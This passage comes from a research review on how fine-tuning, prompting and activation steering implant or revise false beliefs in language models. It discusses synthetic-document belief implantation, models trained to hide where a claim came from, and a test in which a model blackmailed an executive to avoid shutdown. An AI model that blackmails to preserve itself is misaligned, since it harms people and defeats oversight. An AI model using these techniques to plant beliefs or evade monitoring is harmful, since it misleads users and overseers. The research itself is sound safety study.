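Success with claims about events after the cutoff is weak evidence that SDF can replace existing beliefs, because the original model had learned nothing that contradicted those claims. The researchers also chose surprising events, such as the fall of Assad, so the false version, in which little changed, often seemed more plausible than the truth. The claims from before the cutoff and the subtle claims are better evidence, and most of them survived the warnings and debates.

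The implanted beliefs in egregious claims were brittle. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was false, it identified the law. In another test, the researchers gave models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely to be real. When the claim was egregious, neither SDF nor prompting made the models choose the false world reliably.

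Before any training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. For most measures of belief, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well SDF worked, so training, like evidence, has to overcome a prior. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor.

These results don't show whether central beliefs are harder to replace than peripheral ones. The claims classed as egregious differ in how much else they would affect. The cake claim, about oven temperature, would change little beyond baking. The claim that Western intelligence agencies fabricated the Berlin Wall would discredit a large part of the historical record. The claim that 2 + 2 has different results in different places comes closest to a background assumption, because accepting it would affect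 what a model could infer from any count or measurement. Slocum and colleagues note that they studied isolated facts, and that larger systems of connected beliefs may behave differently.

More capable models were no harder to mislead. In several families of models with between 1 and 72 billion weights, larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. The researchers couldn't train GPT-4.1 on documents, so they used synthetic conversations instead, and it was among the models that believed the claims most strongly.

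### Whether trained models are only playing a part

SDF may teach a model to play a character who believes the claim. Smith and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models raise the same doubts about belief as prompted ones. For example, if developers train a model to answer wrongly whenever a trigger appears, the model may know that its answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

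Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a false claim was true and compared it with the SDF model. The prompted model asserted the claim when asked directly, but often stopped when also told to scrutinise its answers. When they described situations in which a false answer would cause real harm, the prompted model gave up subtle claims and claims from before the cutoff much more often than the SDF model did.

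They also trained a model to pretend, beginning every training conversation with a system prompt stating that the claims were false but that the model must treat them as true. When they removed this prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. Training a model on documents that simply assumed the claims had a different result.

The models are also unlikely to have just memorised their answers, since models trained only on English documents gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. But a model that never stopped playing a role would pass all these tests. Most of these researchers use a deflationary definition of belief, under which such a role would count as a belief.

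Probes might seem able to settle the matter, because they don't rely on what the model writes. The researchers recorded Llama's internal activity as a long list of numbers, *h*, after each of 200 simple statements, such as whether a named airline was a company or a plant. They then fitted a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the following formula separated the true statements from the false ones:

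probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

When they applied this probe to the implanted claims, it usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious claims. But it did the same for prompted models, which often went back to the true version after a warning. Adding the warning to the context weakened the effect on the probe much more for prompted models than for SDF models. The probe therefore seems to detect what the model is currently treating as true, including claims it would soon abandon. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that their classifier's classifications reversed as a model changed roles.

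Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe, designed to find any consistent internal difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Including implanted truths made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising which topics had appeared in synthetic documents.

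This probe missed all five false claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. It identified the less plausible claims as false. So the model represented the most plausible implanted claims much like ordinary knowledge, and the others differently.

That difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the other claims. The researchers found that the probe had used features associated with false statements and hypothetical scenarios, which would fit pretence, but also features associated with things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may partly have detected how the documents presented the claims.

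### One model for many claims

SDF requires new training for each claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to accept any statement in a marked part of its prompt, so that one model could handle many claims. Their belief rate is the share of responses that rely on the statement and never attribute it to the prompt, even in the chain of thought.

On simple questions, training on 100 facts raised this rate from 9% to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%, a gain of about ten percentage points for each further tenfold increase. When the questions required the model to reason from the false statement, the trained model did almost as well as SDF models that had each learned a single claim. It did worse with events after its knowledge cutoff. Because it had learned nothing about them in training, it tended to mention that the information came from the prompt.

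The beliefs held up less well than those from SDF when a user objected. The user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references contradicted its claim. On a set of 80 facts, the trained model kept the false claim through both objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The user cited no particular reference, so the test measures resistance to pressure more than response to evidence.

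Some other questions contained specific evidence. One prompt stated that Microsoft was founded in Seattle in 1978, and the user mentioned business records of an office in Albuquerque in 1975. A version of Llama trained the same way replied that Albuquerque was an early operational location and that the company was founded later. Quine pointed out that anyone can keep a statement by changing enough others, and this model kept the founding claim by making up an explanation of the records that fit it.

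The method may work less well in larger models. After training on 1,000 or more facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the false statements, but it acted without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. It seems to have treated most of the statements as instructions.

Sutradhar and Roger also used the method to try to make a model assume that its situation was real. They placed Qwen3.6-27B in a fictional company where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without an added statement, and in 8 of 120 when the marked part of the prompt included a statement that the deployment was real. The difference is too small to show an effect. Even without the statement, the model rarely mentioned a test, so there was little suspicion to remove. The researchers do not claim that the model believed such statements about its own situation.

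### Training against the measure of belief

Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the prompt. This stage rewarded the model for acting on the false statement without mentioning the prompt in its answer or chain of thought. The model's belief rate then matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests.

According to the paper, training on this reward makes the belief rate harder to trust, because the reward was almost the same as the measure. A model can earn the reward by believing the statement or by learning not to mention where the statement came from. In one unsuccessful run, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 1.0.

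They therefore looked for signs of disbelief in the model's internal activity, which they hadn't used in the reward. The Jacobian lens is a method for translating activity partway through a model into words. If *h* is the activity at one layer, the lens multiplies it by a matrix *J* that estimates how changes at that layer affect the final layer. The model's own last step, which includes a matrix *U*, then turns the result into a score for every token:

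token scores = *U* × normalise(*J* × *h*)

The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. They took the count just after the model had read the marked statement, and averaged it over several layers:

| Model | Statement in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
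| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one claim | The claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one claim | False claims from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe marked statements | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe marked statements | False | 0.013 |

The last model showed almost no sign of registering the false statements as false. This was already true before the reinforcement learning, so learning to hide its source can't explain the result. Fitting a separate lens to each trained model didn't change the result.

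But a low count could also mean that the model had stopped checking whether marked statements were true, without necessarily believing them. This explanation gets some support from a further test, in which the researchers used well-known false statements and took the count at the end of the system prompt. In the original model, the count was 1.46 for marked statements and 1.74 for unmarked ones. In the trained models, it was at most 0.01 for marked statements, but it also fell to about 0.3 for unmarked ones. Training had therefore made the models less likely to register falsehoods anywhere in the system prompt.

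The readout also did not reliably predict behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, it had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether the model kept a claim when a user objected. Afterwards, the model was somewhat less likely to keep claims with higher counts (a correlation of −0.37).

If the trained model no longer checks marked statements, the training has changed a background assumption as well as many separate beliefs. The model then exempts one part of its prompt from doubt, much as people do with the propositions Wittgenstein called hinges.

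Ordinary SDF also seems to have changed a general assumption unintentionally. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The researchers had invented 24 of these things, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. The average was 0.343 for 25 SDF models, each trained on documents about a single false claim. The probability they gave to real things being real hardly changed. The documents had made the models more likely to treat unfamiliar names as names of real things, even when the names were unrelated to the implanted claim.

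## What training responds to when it entrenches a belief

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of documents that support a claim, so it looks like persuasion by evidence. How similar the two are depends on what a training step does with a document and which features of the documents affect the model's belief.

### A training step and a Bayesian update

Suppose a developer trains a model with weights *W* on a document *d*. The model assigns the document a probability, P(*d*), which is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens. One training step changes the weights to

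*W*′ = *W* + η × ∇log P(*d*)

The gradient, ∇log P(*d*), lists how fast log P(*d*) rises as each weight increases, and η sets the step size. If the step is small enough, log P(*d*) rises by about η times the sum of the squares of those rates, which can't be negative. The step therefore makes the document more probable whether it was written by a pastry chef, a novelist or a language model instructed to deceive.

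Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, a document should not change the probability of a claim it makes if its author would have written it whether or not the claim was true.

However, a model can make a document more probable without believing it, just as a reader can learn what a tabloid usually prints. In one simple case, training would even weigh the source. Suppose the model predicted the document from its probability *p* for a claim *C*:

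P(*d*) = *p* × P(*d* | *C*) + (1 − *p*) × P(*d* | not *C*)

If training could change only the log-odds of *C*, the gradient would be a single number:

gradient = P(*C* | *d*) − *p*

This is the posterior minus the prior. The step would move the belief in the direction given by Bayes' rule, and leave it unchanged if the author would have written the document whether or not the belief was true.

Actual training can also change the likelihoods, and with them the model's assumptions about how reliable such documents are. It updates the model again each time a document is repeated. With a prior of 0.5 and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, Bayes' rule raises the claim's probability to 0.8, and further copies of the document don't change it. Training with η = 1 raises the probability to 0.57 on the first pass, above 0.8 on the seventh, and closer to 1 on every pass after that.

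Some researchers nevertheless describe training as approximately Bayesian. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses the standard training method, which takes steps like the one above on small random samples of the data. If the step size stays constant, the weights first move towards a good fit and then fluctuate around it. With the right settings, the values they pass through approximate a Bayesian posterior. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimated how often standard networks learn each function that fits the training data without error. These frequencies correlated closely with the functions' Bayesian posterior probabilities.

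Even if the same is true of language models, the inference is about which function fits the training text, not about whether the text is true. Computing the posterior means taking the training examples as given, much as the success postulate of AGM theory requires accepting new information. An ideal Bayesian learner of text could conclude that many documents recommend baking cakes at 450°F without having any view on whether that temperature is right.

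Hofweber and colleagues hold the opposing view that training causes beliefs without giving the model reasons for them, as a blow to the head might. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a reason, which no experiment can settle, but researchers can test whether less credible documents have less effect.

### Which features of the documents matter

Slocum and colleagues tested what made their synthetic documents effective by having Claude revise poor ones. The original documents contradicted parts of the invented world, supported the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as "[Name Here]" in place of a name. Removing the contradictions or stating the claim more directly substantially strengthened the resulting beliefs. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

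They then changed the apparent sources of their finished documents. One version used well-known, credible people and institutions, another used fictional but believable ones, and a third had no affiliations or other marks of credibility. All three versions produced about equally strong beliefs. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so either change could have been responsible.

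Models used a claim more widely when the documents they were trained on were more varied. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, the documents were all paraphrases of a single description. When asked directly, models trained on these paraphrases asserted the claim about as often as models trained on more varied documents, but they were much less likely to rely on it in other tasks.

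One language model wrote all the documents to the same specification, so their consistency is weaker evidence than agreement among independent authors who could have disagreed. The effect of variety is also easier to explain by training than by evidence. A model trained on paraphrases practices restating a claim, while one trained on recipes, safety manuals and equipment budgets practices using it.

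### Frequent claims and reliable sources

Earlier research had suggested that when claims in the training data conflict, models favour the more frequent claim (Kang and Choi, 2023) or the more reliable source. The evidence about sources comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, then trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about the aliases and on definitions stating which person each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for definitions that fitted the answers and the other only for definitions that did not.

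In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases. It then answered questions about those people better when their definitions began with the reliable string. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them. The first stage had changed what the model learned from later documents, which makes this one of the clearest cases of training altering an assumption about evidence.

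The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion weights. One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable string. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that began with a string it had never seen than with definitions that began with the reliable string. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this.

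These findings are compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues if a model learns to distinguish sources only when doing so helps it predict other text. In the alias experiment, the string indicated whether a definition would fit the answers. Every source in the synthetic documents supported the same claim, so training didn't reward the model for telling them apart. The revisions also compared famous, fictional and missing sources, but didn't include sources with a record of being wrong.

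Models do take credibility into account when the sources are in the context, as the experiments on sycophancy showed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models also favoured facts from more credible sources when the facts in a prompt conflicted, even when the models could abstain. The conflicting facts were equally plausible, so the experiment doesn't show how much a credible source can offset a claim's implausibility. But it suggests that models can recognise credible sources, and that training on documents may fail to use this ability.

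### Documents labelled as false

Readers have much more reason to discount a document labeled false than one by an obscure author. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. Another version of the notice also identified the false parts. Both versions weakened belief in egregious claims, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. A prefix calling each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" was no more effective.

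The models could understand these notices, since they easily recognised that the documents were false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. Even without a notice, the original Llama model rated the documents for most claims as highly likely to be machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. It may not have used this judgement during training, or it may have recognised that the documents were fake and absorbed their content anyway.

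Training on documents that implanted a belief also led models to rate those documents as more realistic than the original model did. For some plausible claims, the trained models rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A model with an implanted belief is therefore a poor judge of its own training data.

Instructions to pretend prevented belief better than notices did. As the previous section described, training a model on conversations in which it had to pretend that a claim was true didn't implant the belief. Putting a similar instruction at the top of documents only partly prevented it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on pretence changes how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. If so, whether training entrenches a belief depends on whether the model can fit the text by changing something else.

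A smaller experiment found a similar failure with computer code. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on insecure code, with or without warnings not to use it. The original model wrote insecure code in 16.7% of its outputs, compared with 83.3% after training on the code alone and 76.7% after training with the warnings. The percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, so there may have been only about 30 outputs per condition, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the warnings.

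All the outputs from the model trained with warnings also contained the warning, so the model had learned that the warning and the code go together and hadn't ignored the warning. Writing insecure code is also different from believing a claim, so this result shows only that a warning can fail to stop a model from learning the text that follows it.

Correcting the text itself may work better than labelling it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained versions of Qwen3.5 on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, on corrected versions of those posts or on unrelated text. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police there had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training, the researchers asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings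 about the fires.

Of the 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on the unrelated text. Thirteen of the 15 were answers to the ten prompts, out of twelve, that never mentioned arson. The size of the effect is uncertain because the three training runs on the false posts varied, with the claim appearing in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers.

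### Repeating a claim and using it

Training can make a false answer nearly certain without having much effect on decisions that depend on it. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on short false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. Each model then took part in a guessing game in which a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four of the cities, and chose the card that best fit the answers. It always followed the same rule, so its choice changed only if the model's answers did.

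The table shows results for four of the models. The control models had the same training with true statements.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game picks the false capital: control | Game picks the false capital: false training | Game picks the right capital: control | Game picks the right capital: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
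| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

Part of the gap is due to the design of the game, in which the program can correct any single wrong answer. But the gap also appeared in individual answers. On questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side on 42% of boards, compared with about 28% for the controls. Training on the false statements changed how the models completed a particular kind of sentence much more than it changed which city they treated as the capital.

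The opposite mismatch also occurred. With 500 statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still scored the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases, yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the program's choice changed from the right capital to the false one. The false capital's average log-probability per token had been 18.4 below the true one's and was now only 0.15 below, so very little further training would have reversed the model's answer.

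These training statements were short and followed templates, so the gap between answers and decisions is consistent with the effect of variety that Slocum and colleagues found.

### Why some beliefs resist training

A belief may be harder to replace when more of the earlier training text supports it. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, belief in a false claim usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Belief in egregious claims kept growing with more documents. But the researchers estimated each claim's plausibility from the model's own answers and didn't count the pretraining documents that contradicted it, so the evidence for this explanation is still indirect.

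Repeating documents can entrench a belief less than adding new ones, even with the same amount of training. The researchers kept the number of training steps the same and reduced the number of different documents. This made little difference for plausible claims, but for one egregious claim, using 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

The difference suggests a second explanation, that a belief resists training because much of the model's other knowledge supports it. For example, the inverse-square law of gravity is connected to orbits, tides and satellites, and varied documents can address more of these connections than repeated ones. But repeated documents also become easier to predict, which makes their gradients smaller and could explain some of the difference.

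Replacing a resistant belief doesn't seem to require a complicated change to the weights. Slocum and colleagues allowed only a rank-one change to each grid of weights, meaning that the whole change had to be the product of one column of numbers and one row. With this restriction, one pass through the documents worked much worse than usual, but ten passes implanted strong beliefs.

A third explanation is that models are slow to learn new facts of any kind. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about people, places and organisations. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts before the training. At the best stopping point, when the model performed best on new questions, it had learned most of the known facts in its training set but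 only a small fraction of the unknown ones. It did eventually learn them all. But when it was trained on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on other facts it had known well fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% once it had learned the whole set.

These unknown facts were true, and most were obscure, so the experiment shows that the model learned new information slowly, not that it held on to an existing belief. For example, it may have had no belief about where a place called Benedict is. Each fact also appeared as a single question and answer, while synthetic document fine-tuning uses thousands of documents for one claim.

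Slow learning might also follow from a low prior. In the simple case above, where the model explains a document by its belief in the claim, the gradient is 0.3 if the prior is 0.5 but only 0.003 if the prior is 0.001. With the lower prior, the model already has a better explanation of the document, namely that someone wrote it although the claim is false. If training instead raised the probability *p* of an answer directly, the gradient would be 1 − *p*, which is largest for the least probable answers. We would therefore expect slow learning if a model interprets documents before absorbing them, but slow learning doesn't prove that it does, because interference with other facts could also be the cause.

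Correcting an implanted claim may leave some of its effects behind. In the capitals game, Tian and Rizoiu found that training on true statements restored correct answers to direct questions but not the decisions that depended on them. In the bushfire study, models kept asserting that there had been arson arrests even when they no longer gave the inflated number. Connections to other knowledge might explain this, but so might the wording of the posts. Posts that described arrests led models to make false assertions about arrests even when the posts gave the correct number, 24.

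### The same material in training and in context

Several studies have compared fine-tuning a model on some material with placing the same material in its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. One test used descriptions of invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the model had to choose who directed the film. It was almost always right when the descriptions were in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them.

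Guessing among the four names would have scored higher. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had learned to produce at the ends of other sentences, so the result understates how much it had learned about the other names. In tests with nonsense words, the advantage of context was smaller for reversed comparisons but large for simple logical deductions, such as inferring "all glon are X" from "all glon are Y" and "all Y are X".

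The gap also narrowed when the facts were part of a larger structure. The researchers took a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with invented ones. After fine-tuning on articles about it, the model could reverse some of the relations, possibly because other facts provided another route to the answer. If "birds include eagles" appears in training alongside "eagles have wings", the second sentence helps connect eagles with birds. This somewhat supports the idea that connected beliefs are more robust. Context still worked better overall, but it helped little with categories about which the material stated only one fact.

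Fine-tuning does better than learning from context when the task is to learn a pattern. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages with up to 1,024 example strings. They tested whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning usually did better when the test strings came from the same language as the examples, and the two methods did equally well when the strings came from different languages. The results of learning from context varied much more between models and depended on which tokens made up the strings.

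A fine-tuned model may outperform one that learns from context even if it had no more information. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) considers a case where the examples are drawn independently from one task, all fit in the context, and are retained by the model. Under its assumptions, fine-tuning can outperform learning from context by at most what the model loses by failing to use information in its context.

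The two methods also differ in how much they preserve existing assumptions. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* reports that learning from context imposes stronger priors from pretraining, while fine-tuning suppresses features irrelevant to the task. This fits the other results, in which models use their existing assumptions about sources to interpret a document in context, while training can change both those assumptions and the answer.

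Lampinen and colleagues also combined the two methods. They had a model read the training documents in context and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set closed most of the gap with learning from context, and sometimes did better. A developer could similarly have a model assess each document's credibility in context, then train on the assessment with or without the document. The models that absorbed the labelled falsehoods could recognise them as false when asked, so they already had the ability this would require.

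## Experiments that shift a model's prior from inside

Fine-tuning can change a model's answer and its trust in sources at the same time, which makes it hard to study either change alone. Activation steering is more limited because it leaves the weights and the context unchanged. The model's internal activity at one layer is a list of numbers, *v*. Researchers choose a direction, *d*, which is another list of the same length, and add *m* × *d* to *v*, where *m* is the strength of the steering.

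Researchers often find the direction by running the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, averaging its activity over each set, and subtracting the second average from the first. Adding the result to the model's activity should push the model towards behaviour that fits the first set, and subtracting it should push the model towards behaviour that fits the second.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that examples in the context change a model's belief by adding evidence, while steering changes it by shifting the prior. In one of their tasks, which uses flipped labels, the context contains sentences from financial news labeled "positive", "neutral" or "negative", with the labels rotated so that each stands for a different sentiment. The model then has to label a new sentence.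 It starts out assuming that the labels have their usual meanings, and every example is evidence against that.

### A formula for evidence and steering

Let *c* be the hypothesis that the labels are rotated. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is an addition:

log odds of *c* = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the examples

The first term is the starting log odds, *b*, which is negative if the model begins by favouring the ordinary labels. If every example counted equally, the second term would grow in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. But earlier studies had found that each further example improves a model's predictions by less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the *n*th example adds *A*/*n*^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Together, *N* examples then add approximately

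*A* × *N*^(1−α) / (1 − α) = γ*N*^(1−α)

Here γ stands for *A*/(1 − α). It measures how much the examples count, and α measures how quickly their effect diminishes.

For steering, they assume that the model represents the hypothesis linearly. This means that the log odds of *c* equal *k* × (*d*·*v*) plus a constant, where *d*·*v* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Replacing *v* with *v* + *m* × *d* raises the log odds by *k* × *m* × (*d*·*d*). Neither *k* nor *d*·*d* depends on the text, so a single constant, *a*, can stand for their product. The full formula is

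log odds of *c* = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

The balance tips towards *c* when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

*N*\* = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose that *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative. The examples add √*N*, so without steering the balance tips at 16 examples. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, it tips at 4, and if steering subtracts 2, it tips at 36. The table shows the probability of the rotated labels in each case:

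| Examples | Steering subtracts 2 | No steering | Steering adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The effect of steering on the probability depends on how many examples the model has already seen. Adding 2 to the log odds raises the probability by 0.38 at 16 examples but by less than 0.02 at 64. Near the tipping point, a slight change in the steering or the number of examples can therefore change the model's behaviour suddenly.

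### How well the formula fits

In the flipped-label task, Bigelow and colleagues used the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's average activity with rotated labels and with ordinary ones as the steering direction. They then varied the steering strength and the number of examples, and measured the probability the model gave to the rotated label. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths they had not used to fit the constants.

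Their main experiments used five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and outlook. The examples in the context contained answers that a particular character would give and the model would normally avoid. For each set, they tried 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, and averaged the model's answers over 100 random selections of examples. They fitted only four constants (*a*, *b*, γ and α) to the resulting 725 averages.

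| Model | Correlation with held-out behaviour | Correlation for tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These are all small open models. The formula also fitted the larger Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.98, though that model needed only a few examples to adopt a character. The fit was weaker (0.87) for traits that Llama 3.1 8B already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

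The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both the formula and the model's behaviour rise from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve, and they would agree well at the flat ends even if the formula were slightly wrong. Most of the held-out steering strengths also lay between strengths used in the fit. The tipping points are a harder test because they depend on where the curve rises. But the formula's constants are specific to each model and task, so predicting how many examples a new task will need requires first measuring some of the model's behaviour on it.

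The formula works only within a limited range of steering strengths. With much stronger steering, the model's answers approached chance, however many examples it had seen. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may not represent the belief linearly, or that their method may have failed to find the right direction. The formula also covers only two-way choices, so for the flipped-label task, which has three labels, it compares the rotated label with the other two combined.

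The same average over prompts can have several explanations. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B at most eight examples with flipped labels. On two sets of film reviews with two labels each, the model chose the flipped label about 52% of the time after eight examples. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot give a label a new meaning in models of this size. According to the formula, eight examples might be close to the tipping point, and more would complete the change. But a model that was confused and guessing would also score about 50%, as would one that fully accepted the new labels in half of the prompts and rejected them in the rest.

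### Whether steering really changes a prior

The constant that the formula adds to the log odds could come from a prior, a single piece of evidence, or a tendency to produce certain words. Adding 2, for example, multiplies the odds by about 7.4, as would evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7.4. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a simplified language model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially with the steering strength. This supports the additive form of the formula, but it fits a bias towards particular words as well as it fits a change in belief.

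Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether editing a model's internal state changes what it calculates from or only its answer. They trained a model with seven billion weights to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the model's internal record of one state without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. The edit had therefore changed what the model was calculating from, as well as its answer.

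A common steering method gave less reassuring results on two language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the model's activity with good examples of the task and its activity with scrambled ones. Vectors the size of that natural difference did very little. Steering can thus produce the right answer without recreating, at that layer, the state that examples would have produced. Bigelow and colleagues used a different method, so their steering may still change something that acts as a prior in the model, but the close fit of their formula can't establish that it does.

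Another way to test a steered belief is to see how it responds to new evidence, as *Same Answer, Different Future* does with records of coin tosses. The researchers subtracted a model's average activity on records with 25% heads from its activity on records with 75% heads, and added the difference once, at the end of a record. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the prediction for the next toss about as much as a real difference between records did. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the steered difference in predictions remained, compared with 42% of a natural one. An equally long passage about a town library did not remove the steered difference, so the new evidence was responsible. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly, but Qwen3.8-27B kept the steered difference at least as well as a natural one.

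Bigelow and colleagues' steering stays in place while the model reads the evidence, which makes it more like an assumption stored in the weights. When the coin researchers also kept their push in place, it shifted the log odds, and later evidence did not remove the shift. But the push also weakened the models' response to evidence. In Qwen3-8B, the slope of the predicted probability of heads against the proportion of heads in sixteen new tosses fell from 0.67 to 0.10. Some of that fall is expected, because a probability near 0 or 1 has less room to move. The push shifted the log odds by at most 2.3, though, and starting from even odds, a shift of that size would reduce the response to a small piece of evidence only to about a third of its original size. Steering may therefore sometimes change γ as well as *b*.

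### Shifting a prior and changing how evidence counts

If the formula is right, enough examples will overcome any finite *b*, because the evidence term grows without limit as long as γ is above 0 and α is below 1. An entrenched assumption would then differ from a weak one only in how many examples it takes to overturn it. In the flipped-label task, ordinary text in the context overcame even the meaning of a familiar word, with the weights fixed.

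However, the number of examples needed can become impractical. With α = 0.8 and the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the balance tips at 1,024 examples. If *b* is −8 instead of −4, it tips at 32,768. An assumption might therefore be revisable in principle but require more evidence than fits into a context.

More importantly, the argument depends on an unexamined assumption about γ. With α = 0.5, lowering γ to 0.1 raises the tipping point from 16 examples to 1,600, and with γ = 0 no number of examples is enough. In the flipped-label task, γ is positive for any model that understands the task, because ordinary and rotated labels predict different examples. But when the question is whether an event is real or perfectly staged, γ is 0, because both possibilities predict the same reports.

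An assumption that helps determine what counts as evidence belongs in γ. Bigelow and colleagues fitted one γ for each model and task, and used steering to shift the prior. They therefore tested whether evidence can overcome a strong prior, which is easier than changing a background assumption in the full sense. They did not test whether evidence could make a model give more or less weight to later evidence of the same kind.

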